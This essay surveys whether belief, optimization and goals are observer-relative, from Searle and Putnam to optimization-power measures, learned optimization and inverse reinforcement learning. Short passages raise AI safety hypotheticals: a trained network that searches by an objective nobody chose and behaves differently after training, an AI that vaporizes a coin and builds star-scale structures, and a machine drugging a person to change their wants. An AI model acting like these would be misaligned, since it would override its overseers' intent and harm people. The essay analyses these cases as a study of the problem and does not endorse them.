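Searle called a feature observer-relative if it could not exist without conscious agents, and *intrinsic* if it could, like the pumping of a heart. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) applied this distinction to computers. A circuit's voltages are intrinsic, he argued, but they are zeros and ones only because someone treats them that way.

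Searle thought that anything could be a computer under the textbook definition of computation. By that definition, he argued, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He conceded that a stricter definition would probably exclude the wall. But his main objection was that a physical process becomes a computation only when someone interprets it as one, and a stricter definition wouldn't change that. In the same way, a natural object shaped like a chair wouldn't function as a chair until someone used it or regarded it as one.

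Searle thought that someone doing long division consciously follows the rules, which explains the answer they reach, whereas a computer only behaves as if it were following rules. In his view, the intentional stance towards a chess computer describes content we read into the machine, while the content of human minds is intrinsic.

Dennett had proposed explaining intelligence by dividing it among simpler and simpler parts. Searle illustrated this with a computer that multiplies six by eight. It multiplies by repeated addition, adds by converting the numbers to binary, and at the lowest level only changes zeros and ones. Dennett thought the lowest level needed no intelligence. Searle objected that someone outside the system still has to interpret the lowest level as zeros and ones.

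*True Believers* gives an account of representation that doesn't need an interpreter of this kind. For Dennett, an internal state represents something because of its role in controlling the behaviour of a system that the intentional strategy predicts. A thermostat's state turns the boiler on or off whether or not anyone is watching. Searle would say that this role still doesn't give the thermostat the intrinsic content that a human thought has. Predicting the thermostat's behaviour can't settle the dispute, because Searle and Dennett would make the same predictions.

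Searle also argued that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the hardware, whereas Dennett thought that a pattern which lets us predict the effects of a change is enough for causation. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window would attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to people would affect the turnout more than changing its colour. An explanation of the crowd should therefore mention the sign's meaning.

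Searle could accept this example, since he thought people's beliefs were intrinsic. Computers are a harder case for him, because we also explain the effect of pressing a key by saying which text editor the machine was running. Searle allowed such explanations but thought they depended on the intentions of the machine's programmers.

### Putnam's rock

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a more detailed argument of this kind in 1988. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains the argument and replies to it. A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. The automaton in Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B.

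Consider a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its surroundings constantly affect it, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. Let s₁ stand for all its conditions during the first minute, s₂ for those during the second, and so on up to s₇. Then define:

a = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇

b = s₂ or s₄ or s₆

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Putnam concluded that the rock implements the automaton, and the same method works for any other automaton without inputs. If implementing the right automaton of this kind were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

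Chalmers objected that Putnam had matched only one run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, a system must go from a to b however it got into a. It must also have the right transitions for states that never came up in that run. Putnam's definitions don't cover what would have happened if someone had kicked the rock at 12:03.

Suppose a room is cold for three minutes and then warm, so the thermostat keeps the boiler on for three minutes and then turns it off. We can label the rock's successive states over the same period "on, on, on, off". But if the room had warmed up a minute earlier, the thermostat would have turned the boiler off earlier, while the rock would probably have gone through much the same states, and our labels would no longer have matched what the thermostat did.

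Chalmers then showed that his requirement was easier to meet than it seemed. To implement an automaton without inputs, an object needs only a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but an object with the right outputs can do so if it has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs. For example, a machine that answers zero to every number would, with such a dial and record, implement a machine that tests whether each number is prime and then answers zero regardless of the result.

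To avoid this result, Chalmers used automata whose states have several parts, like the cells of a computer's memory. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's rules require. Very few objects meet this condition for a complex program.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that, over a limited time, any open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program on a given input. He concluded that a system's functional organisation can't explain feelings and visual experiences. This follows only if what a system would have done in other circumstances makes no difference to what it experiences now.

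Even if Bishop is right about experience, the rock doesn't have beliefs in Dennett's sense. The intentional strategy has to predict responses to situations that haven't happened yet, but Putnam could label the rock's conditions only after working out what the automaton would do. The labels therefore add no predictive power, and neither does saying that the lectern wants to stay put.

Millhouse (2021) proposed a test that could distinguish such cases. If a physical system really has a certain pattern, a short program should be able to translate the system's states into that pattern. A program that translated the rock's states into the steps of a word processor would probably need a separate entry for almost every step.

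### Block's lookup table

In 1981, the American philosopher Ned Block described a harder case for Dennett, in which a system has the right counterfactual behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he defended *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. Block argued that two systems could behave alike in all circumstances, actual or possible, and yet one might be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently.

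Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within a fixed time, such as an hour, and store them all in a machine. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and gives the next reply in it. It could answer any remark sensibly without working anything out. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that its replies show only the intelligence of the programmers.

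No one could build this machine. If a conversation has 30 exchanges and the person could make any of 1,000 remarks at each one, the table must cover 10⁹⁰ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dennett made a related argument, though not in reply to Block, that the brain must use some general principles of representation instead of storing every response. He reasoned that adding 10% more possible inputs to a system tends to make it many times more complex, yet the brain is compact and fast and can learn new words almost without limit.

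Dennett concluded from this that his definition of belief, though it mentions only behaviour, severely constrains what a believer is like inside. Block can accept that every intelligent system we meet has a rich internal organisation. His objection is about what intelligence is, not how to recognise it, so it requires only a machine that is possible in principle.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* offers the reply that the machine's use of language, rather than its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine certainly behaves differently from a person once the hour is over, because it has nothing left to say. But Block's programmers could extend the table to cover a lifetime, and Chalmers asked whether a finite table is any more limited than a human being, whose life is also finite.

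An interpretationist who accepts that the extended table has beliefs has to explain why looking up replies that other people wrote should count as believing them. They could instead add a requirement about what happens inside a believer, but they would then give up the claim that being well predicted is all there is to having beliefs.

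## Optimization: what the system does and what the measurer chooses

Researchers in artificial intelligence disagree over whether to define optimization by what a system does or by what happens inside it, much as philosophers disagree about belief. A chess program that usually wins steers games towards outcomes that random moves would rarely reach, and most people would say it optimizes for winning. A bottle cap also brings about an otherwise unlikely outcome by keeping in water that would evaporate or spill, but few people would call it an optimizer. The proposed definitions treat such cases differently, and each leaves some choice to the observer.

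### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure optimization in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The measurer lists the possible outcomes and ranks them by how much the agent prefers them. Then the measurer counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred, including that one, and divides by the total:

optimization power of x = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of all outcomes)

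If there are 1,024 outcomes and the best one occurs, the fraction is 1/1,024 and the power is 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction.

Suppose a second measurer cares less about detail and sorts the same 1,024 outcomes into 512 good and 512 bad. The outcome that occurred is one of 512 equally good outcomes, so the fraction is 1/2 and the power is 1 bit. A third measurer, who ranked that outcome last, would get 0 bits for the same event.

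Counting outcomes treats them as equally likely without optimization, which they seldom are. Yudkowsky therefore allowed the measurer to weight them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a default probability distribution, so 2 bits means that the probability of doing at least this well by default was 1/4. For example, a thermostat might keep a room within one degree of 20°C. If the unheated room would be in that range with a probability of 1/16 in January and 1/2 in May, the thermostat scores 4 bits in January and 1 bit in May, although its wiring is the same.

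The score also depends on the set of outcomes. If the first measurer's list had included another 1,047,552 outcomes, all worse and with the same weight as the rest, the same event would have scored 20 bits.

The measurer must also decide when to look, since a room's temperature, for example, varies during the day. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that ranks can't be averaged over time because they are not amounts. The measurer can only pick the worst moment, the middle one or some other position in the ranking, and this choice is another free parameter.

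A recent definition writes some of these inputs out, much as Yudkowsky did with the admirer in "attractiveness". In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), an optimizer is a function of three arguments:

Ω(k, g, p) = a probability distribution over states of the world

Here k is the optimizing power, g gives each state a value, and p is the distribution before any optimization. With k = 0 the result is p. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and it approaches the highest value of any state. Describing a machine as a powerful optimizer is therefore incomplete without specifying g and p.

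### What the number leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. That requires a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly someone prefers it. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. One action always leads to the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability, for an expected utility of 2. Yet the second action scores higher on Yudkowsky's measure, averaging 0.79 bits to the first action's 0.58.

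*Optimisation Measures* (2023), which uses this example, looked for a better measure of optimization, one as standard as Claude Shannon's bits are for information. It set six requirements, including that the number should increase whenever expected utility does, and that it should stay the same if someone multiplies all the utilities by a positive number or adds a constant to them. The only measures that meet all six are expected utility with a suitably chosen zero point and scale. Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up one requirement and measuring the smallest change to the default distribution that would achieve a result at least as good. With the measure of change used there, forcing a fair coin to land heads with certainty counts as infinitely many bits, compared with 1 bit by Yudkowsky's measure. Both proposals still need a default distribution and someone's preferences.

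The number also doesn't measure effort. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader imagines an AI that wants only to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. It vaporizes the coin and then builds structures around a star to power an endless search for signs that it was tricked, but it can't score more than about 1 bit. Another reader compares two tasks that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two outputs succeed, so the task scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song when played as a sound file. Far more outputs succeed, so the song scores fewer bits, but it is much harder to write. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people immediately see the short program that solves it. Someone who could only try outputs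 at random would find it harder than the song. Difficulty therefore depends on who is searching, and his measure doesn't take that into account.

### Choosing the default

Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport, though he can't predict any of the turns. With ten junctions and three choices at each, there are 59,049 routes. If only one gets there on time, the friend achieves about 16 bits of optimization relative to a driver who turns at random.

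But Yudkowsky doesn't believe that his friend turns at random. He is almost certain they will arrive, whichever turns the friend takes, so the score computed from his actual beliefs is close to zero. The essay *Meaning and Agency*, quoted in the discussion of *Optimisation Measures*, observes that the measurer has to forget the driver's skill while remembering everything else about the city. Doing this in general requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent, so the measure works better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

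A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that nothing would count as an optimizer for someone who knew everything. Another replied that the measurer can know an optimizer is present and still work out what would happen without it. The measure then doesn't require ignorance, but the measurer still has to choose what would happen in the optimizer's absence. Without the thermostat, the boiler might be off, or stuck on, or someone might work it by hand, and each possibility gives a different default and a different number of bits.

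### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an *optimizing system* without referring to preferences. It is a system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so after disturbances.

Flint began with a short program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction reduces the error. If someone changes the estimate to 5 while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

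A ball in a bowl also fits the definition. It settles at the bottom from any starting point inside the rim and returns there if nudged. But it resists only a few kinds of disturbance. A barrier in its path would stop it, whereas a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Flint concluded that optimization is a matter of degree, with the ball near the weak end.

A thermostat qualifies when taken together with its room and boiler. The room might reach 20°C from any temperature between 5 and 20, and return to it after someone opens a window for ten minutes. Turning the dial a little gives the system a new target without making it less robust. Flint calls this *retargetability*. The ball lacks it, because moving its resting place requires reshaping the bowl. Engineers also build controllers without a target dial. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*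 (2021) describes connecting an optimization algorithm to a physical system so that it drives the system to its best steady state without an external set-point.

Flint's tree grows in a sealed space with soil and air. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree is fully grown. Cutting off a branch changes which arrangement the tree reaches, but it keeps growing, and it may sprout again even if cut down at the base. The tree can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Damaging the DNA in a few cells makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Flint thought that people who look for a central mind with intentions in such a system are projecting their picture of themselves onto it.

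### What Flint's definition leaves open

Flint's definition removes the ranking, but the measurer still has to make several other choices, including where to draw the system's boundary. A thermostat on a shop shelf moves nothing towards 20°C. If the boundary includes the room and boiler but not the fuel supply, the system works only until the tank is empty. Flint recognized that every such system eventually runs down, and suggested assuming an outside source of power or specifying a time limit.

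The measurer also chooses the target set. If the target is "no ball is moving", billiard balls in motion reach it from any starting arrangement and despite any nudge, just as the ball in the bowl reaches its target. Flint denied that the billiard balls are an optimizing system, because if someone moves one, they all come to rest in different places. That verdict is right for targets that specify where the balls stop, but not for "no ball is moving".

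The observer also decides which disturbances count. The ball recovers from a push, but not if someone turns it into a cube. A thermostat recovers from an open window but not from a cut wire. No system recovers from every disturbance, so a system can only be robust to particular ones.

Finally, the target set must be small compared with the basin, which requires a way to measure size. Flint used this condition to exclude the universe as a whole. The universe is moving towards maximum entropy, but if we measure size by the volume of microstates, nearly all its possible states are already close to the maximum, so the target is almost as large as the basin. Flint's definition therefore needs something like Yudkowsky's weighting, though only to tell a small target from a large one.

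A review published with Flint's essay objects that the definition merely restates the mathematical concept of an attractor. It also objects that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent reach its goal in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Bacteria spreading through a population and a planet warming out of control would also count as optimizing systems, although they call for different precautions from an AI. Flint did distinguish optimizing systems from goal-directed agents, and he classed the tree only as an optimizing system, so the objection is mainly to how much he expected from his definition.

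### The bottle cap, the liver and the Go player

In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan criticized definitions under which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. By that test, a bottle cap optimizes for keeping water in the bottle. Filan, who credited the example to Abram Demski, thought this plainly wrong, because the cap is a rigid object and whoever designed it did the optimizing.

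Yudkowsky could avoid this problem because he held that one should call something an optimizer only if the label helps predict it and no better description makes the label unnecessary. Like Dennett's lectern, the bottle cap fails this test. Filan accepted that the test excludes the cap but was uneasy about it, because a program can be easy to predict from its code and still seem to optimize.

He offered his own liver as a harder case. The liver is too complicated for a simple mechanical description. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so it makes his bank balance far higher. But it would be odd to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. It breaks down waste products and makes proteins, and his income depends on this only because he has to be alive to earn it.

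Flint's definition handles the cap better. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a drop outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A person earning money is part of an optimizing system, but Flint rejected the question of whether the liver is the optimizer, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

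In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan described the opposite problem, an optimizer that fails the comparison with absence. He imagines playing Go and choosing his moves carefully, unaware that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Filan's side would be more likely to win without him, but he is obviously not trying to lose. One commenter replied that Filan falls short as an optimizer of "my side wins" but does well as an optimizer of "I win by myself". The commenter accepted that this approach could fit some goal to any behaviour, and proposed requiring the goal to be simple in some background language to prevent this. The choice of language then becomes part of the frame, as it does when measuring the complexity of a string.

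### Search inside the system

Filan suspected that a good definition would have to mention the algorithm a system runs. He wanted people to be able to tell whether a program optimizes by inspecting it, because running it might be dangerous. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer in this way, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well by an objective it explicitly represents.

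By this definition, a chess program that compares possible moves is an optimizer. So is the training process that adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors, but the trained network usually isn't. The bottle cap isn't one either, because it runs no algorithm. It was its designer who searched for a shape that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned that training might produce a network that itself searches, with an objective that nobody chose.

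Evan Hubinger explained the choice of definition when Filan interviewed him on the podcast AXRP (2021). Researchers want to know how likely training is to produce an optimizer. A network that searches and a network that relies on rules of thumb may behave identically during training and differently afterwards. Which one training produces depends partly on which is simpler for it to find, and nobody can estimate this without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. Filan objected that training selects mostly for behaviour, and that researchers know much more about behaviour than about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed that training selects mostly for behaviour, but replied that when two networks behave alike, something else must determine which one it produces.

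The definition has drawbacks. It excludes the tree, which regrows after someone cuts it down, and an ordinary thermostat. A second thermostat might predict the temperature with the boiler on and with it off, then choose whichever brings the room closer to 20°C. With suitable settings, it could switch the boiler at exactly the same moments as the first, but only the second would meet the definition, because it searches through options, even though there are just two. A program that played perfect draughts from a complete table of moves would not meet it either. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that they did not know whether search is necessary, or sufficient, for a system to pursue an objective coherently, which was the behaviour that worried them.

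Someone also has to decide which physical events count as representing an objective or comparing options. Searle would say that this makes the search observer-relative, but Chalmers's conditions for implementing a program limit the choice. The search may be easy to identify in a program written by people, but researchers may disagree about whether a partial comparison of a few options in a trained network counts as a search.

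One reader of Filan's essay went further and claimed that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't know how the system works. Bubbles in boiling water seem to be born, grow, split and die, but nobody who knows the physics thinks they are alive. Filan replied that he fully understood certain optimization algorithms and could reproduce them at will, and they still seemed to him to optimize. His reply shows that people can call something an optimizer without being ignorant of how it works, but whether the label applies may still depend on how they choose to define it.

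### What every measurer can agree on

How a system moves and responds to a given disturbance is a physical fact, and an observer can be wrong about it. Flint took the basin of his square-root program to include every number the computer can store. The basin is actually smaller, and its edges depend on the program's arithmetic, not on what anyone prefers or calls the program. If someone changes the estimate to −1, the program settles at −1.414, the negative square root of two. If they change it to 100, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the program never settles.

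Even convergence depends on which variables one follows. If the ball, the bowl and the air form a closed system, Jaynes's explanation of the second law implies that the number of possible microstates does not fall as the ball settles. The ball's position and speed converge because friction transfers its energy to molecules that nobody is tracking. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a switch whose unknown position determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into the safe position removes one bit of entropy from it, and that entropy must go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat. People call this an improvement because they care about the switch and not the photon.

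Once the variables, the disturbances and the time limit are fixed, observers with opposite preferences will record the same convergence. Someone who wants the room at 20°C and someone who hates that temperature will both find that the room returns to it after the window is shut. The first may credit the thermostat with 4 bits of optimization and the second with none, but each can calculate the other's figure from the other's ranking and default distribution. They can also agree that the thermostat is an optimizing system by Flint's definition but not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

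## Why behaviour alone does not fix a goal

Observers can agree on everything a thermostat would do and still disagree about its goal. One may think it aims to keep the room at 20°C, another that it aims to burn fuel whenever the room is cold, and a third that it has no goal and merely follows a rule. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have proved that even someone who knew what a system would do in every possible situation could fit many different goals to it.

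### A reward of zero

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number, called the *reward*, for what it does. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation, and a policy is optimal if no other policy collects more total reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward from a policy. This is useful for tasks such as driving, which are easier to demonstrate than to score.

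In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the main difficulty, which is that a large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every policy then collects the same total.

Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the condition for rewards that depend only on the state the system is in. For every state s and every action a, the policy π is optimal if

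Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and V(s′) is the system's expected total reward from s′ onwards if it keeps to its policy. The condition means that no single departure from the policy increases the expected total reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, V is too, and both sides are always equal.

Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats the others by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, under which all policies score the same. But the preference comes from the researcher, and nothing in the observed behaviour supports it.

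Watching the system in more environments removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose a robot chooses the kitchen over the charger, and the charger over the door. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 would explain this, and so would 10, 1 and 0. But as Lazzati and Metelli point out, rewards that explain the same behaviour can lead to different policies in a new setting. Given a choice between the charger and a gamble with even odds of the kitchen or the door, the robot would take the charger under the first set of rewards and the gamble under the second. If it takes the gamble only when the chance of the kitchen is above 70%, the charger is worth 7 on this scale.

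The zero reward still fits the robot's choices, but only if a robot that doesn't care where it goes might happen to choose this consistently. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch considered agents that choose better actions more often, but not always, according to a known formula. Such an agent would choose at random if its reward were zero, so consistent choices count against a zero reward. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its reward up to a constant.

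### Any policy maximizes something

Suppose a machine presses its left button in every prime-numbered second and its right button in all the others. It's easy to write a utility function that this machine maximizes. The function gives each possible history one point for every second in which the machine pressed the button its policy prescribes. No other policy can score higher. The same method works for any policy, including one that depends on everything that has happened so far. If the policy is random, the function can give a point for any action the policy might take.

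Any behaviour is consistent with the claim that a system maximizes some utility function, as long as the function may depend on the system's whole history. Such a function also can't help predict what the system will do, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the system's policy.

The claim that someone maximizes utility becomes informative if we restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose a trader pays a cent to exchange an apple for a banana, another cent to exchange the banana for a cherry, and a third to exchange the cherry for the original apple. He ends up with the same apple and three cents less. If his utility depends only on what he owns at the end, and he prefers more money to less, he isn't maximizing it. If he enjoys trading and his utility can include that, he might be. Whether his behaviour counts as irrational therefore depends on what the observer allows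 his utility to depend on.

### One policy, three explanations

The results so far assume that the agent pursues its reward well. People often don't. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They represented a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy, π = p(R), and wants to infer p and R from it.

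Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner produces π from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward is. A person's behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward, even for an observer who can predict it perfectly.

The thermostat gives a small example. Let R be 1 for turning the boiler on in a cold room or off in a warm one, and 0 for doing the opposite. Three explanations fit:

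- a rational planner, which picks the action with the highest reward, has the reward R;
- an anti-rational planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, has the reward −R;
- a planner that just carries out the thermostat's rule has a reward of zero.

Under the second explanation, the thermostat's goal is to have the boiler off in a cold room, and it fails every time. More observations can't refute this, absurd as it sounds, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, observed or not.

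Armstrong and Mindermann also give a less absurd example, in which opposite goals lead to the same action because the beliefs differ too. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. She can fold, which lets Bob win, or call, which wins unless Bob holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites, and in both cases she acts rationally given her beliefs.

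An observer could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people already make many assumptions when they judge one another in this way. The observer would have to assume, for instance, that Alice isn't trying to lose and failing.

The choice of explanation matters to someone who wants to help Alice, but not to someone who only wants to predict her. Suppose a machine must press one of two buttons, one worth 1 to her and the other −1, with no information about which is which. Pressing the wrong button leaves her 2 worse off than pressing the right one. Tossing a coin leaves her 1 worse off on average, and no other method has a smaller worst-case average loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever policy the machine follows, under some reward it falls short of the best policy by at least half as much as the worst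 possible policy could.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right one

The obvious objection is that the anti-rational explanation is needlessly complicated. To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest program that outputs both its planner and its reward.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy has a million bits. Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward" to any explanation of the policy gives a program for the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than a million bits. But a few extra instructions are enough to turn the policy into any of the three explanations above. If these take 100 bits, all three explanations are within about 100 bits of the shortest possible one.

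The explanation we want is probably longer than its rivals, because it must specify which of the person's choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how much of each offer came from this bias and why the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details add 1,000 bits and each bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the explanation we want starts out at least 2⁹⁰⁰ times less probable than its rivals.

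Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the intended explanation is longer, but they couldn't prove it because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation. Part of their evidence was that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and that some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument. If the policy alone determined which choices were mistakes, one would expect more agreement.

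They did prove that an explanation has nearly the same complexity as its mirror image, which puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. This holds in any programming language that can express a minus sign briefly. Designing a language to make the intended explanation short would require knowing that explanation first. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations above, but not others that divide the complexity more evenly.

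The shortest program for a policy may itself contain something like a goal, which makes the result less damaging than it may appear. For a strong chess player's policy, the shortest program is probably a search for winning moves, since a list of moves for every position would be enormous. Under the third explanation, the player has no reward and simply runs this program, but the program still searches for checkmate. Looking for the shortest program therefore reveals the search but leaves open whether to call checkmate the player's goal.

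### What the extra assumptions do

An observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour to choose among explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Dennett's intentional strategy makes some of them explicit, such as that an agent is rational until it makes mistakes.

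Different assumptions about how people choose can lead to opposite conclusions about what they prefer. One common assumption is that people err only at random, so they choose what they prefer more often than not. Suppose a man on a diet eats cake most evenings and regrets it. A program built on this assumption will infer that he prefers eating cake to keeping his diet. A program that allows for temptation may infer the reverse from the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any method of inferring rewards needs some model of how behaviour depends on preferences, and that no simple model fully describes that relationship in people.

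A wrong assumption is especially dangerous if a machine can change the person it is meant to serve. Suppose a drug would make someone spend all day stacking coins. They might still be rational and now want stacked coins, or the drug might have overridden what they want. Both explanations fit the behaviour, and a machine might give them the drug even if it thinks the first is very unlikely. If the machine can achieve only 1% of what they really want but 100% of the coin-stacking, a 2% probability that they would want stacked coins is enough to make the drug look worthwhile.

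People may still have particular goals that an observer can't identify from their behaviour. Going from "I can't tell from Alice's behaviour what she wants" to "Alice wants nothing in particular" would be an example of Jaynes's form (B). Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the procedure she follows might settle the question. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants Bob. But an observer would have to know which part of the procedure stands for her chance of winning, and that is much harder to find in a brain than in a program with labelled variables.

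An interpretationist can't appeal to the procedure so easily. If wanting money is just being well predicted as a rational agent who wants money, then Alice's goal is indeterminate whenever treating her as a rational agent with a different goal predicts her behaviour equally well in every situation. But interpretationism does exclude the anti-rational explanation, because its definition of a goal includes rationality.

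### Four choices behind "is it an agent?"

Abel and colleagues use the zero-reward result in their argument that agency depends on a frame. They require an observer to make four choices, which correspond to four conditions drawn from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's 2009 definition: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.

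The choice of boundary is the easiest to accept. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on how they are using it. If a program uses a neural network to choose its actions, one can draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and quantities such as the optimal policy change accordingly. But this choice determines which system the question is about. A person with a stick weighs more than the person alone, but that doesn't make weight depend on the observer. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may be a special case and don't rely on it alone.

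Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives the boundary more importance. Like Flint, Samengo looks for systems that end up in a few final states from many initial ones, which lowers their entropy. In one example, an imaginary demon guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only to the left. To an observer who draws the boundary around the gas, it gathers on the left from any starting arrangement and so appears to have the goal of shrinking. If the boundary also includes the demon's memory, which records where each molecule came from, the entropy stays the same and the system no longer appears to have a goal.

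Samengo doesn't conclude that observers can assign goals arbitrarily. If the demon stops working at weekends, an observer who thinks that the gas has the goal of shrinking will make false predictions on those days. An observer who includes the demon will avoid these errors, but has more to keep track of.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different objection, that if a system needs an outside agent to separate it from its surroundings, that agent needs another agent to draw its own boundary, and so on. This infinite regress arises only if someone has to draw the boundary before the system can be an agent. A train moves at 100 km/h relative to the track even if nobody measures it, and a system could likewise be an agent relative to a boundary that nobody has drawn.

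For some systems, an observer has a reason to prefer one boundary. *A Matter of Time* (2026) calls a living thing autonomous if it regenerates the structures that hold it together as they decay. A cell rebuilds its own membrane, so the membrane is a natural boundary. A thermostat doesn't repair its casing, so an observer has more freedom in choosing its boundary.

The second condition is that the system is the source of its own actions. A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. Drawing on earlier work on discovering agents in causal models, Abel and colleagues argue that whether a system meets this condition can depend on which variables the model includes. But they claim only that such cases exist, and some choices of variables are bad. For example, a model that leaves out the wrecking ball can't predict that the wall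 will stay up if nobody swings the ball.

On the goal condition, Abel and colleagues observe that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always gives the same setting could be said to have the goal of giving that setting, and a rock could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether attributing the goal is useful. They are right that a principle is needed, but it need not be arbitrary. The rock's goal fails Dennett's test because attributing it, like attributing a goal to the lectern, adds no predictive power.

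The fourth condition is adaptation. An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature but never changes its rule, so it adapts only if any change in output counts as adaptation, rather than just a change of rule. This is more like the ambiguity of a word than the way velocity depends on the observer's frame of reference. Observers may choose different meanings of "adaptation", but they can all agree that the thermostat responds to the temperature and that its rule stays the same.

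Abel and colleagues argue that each condition for agency depends on a frame, and infer that agency does too. The inference needs a further step. Suppose a system had a goal only in frames in which it was not the source of its actions. Both conditions would depend on the frame, but the system would not be an agent in any frame. To exclude such cases, they would have to define a frame precisely and prove which choices an observer can combine, and they leave both to later work. Their claims also cover only "many" or "nearly all" systems, so a dog might still be an agent in every reasonable frame, and a brick might not be an agent in any of them.

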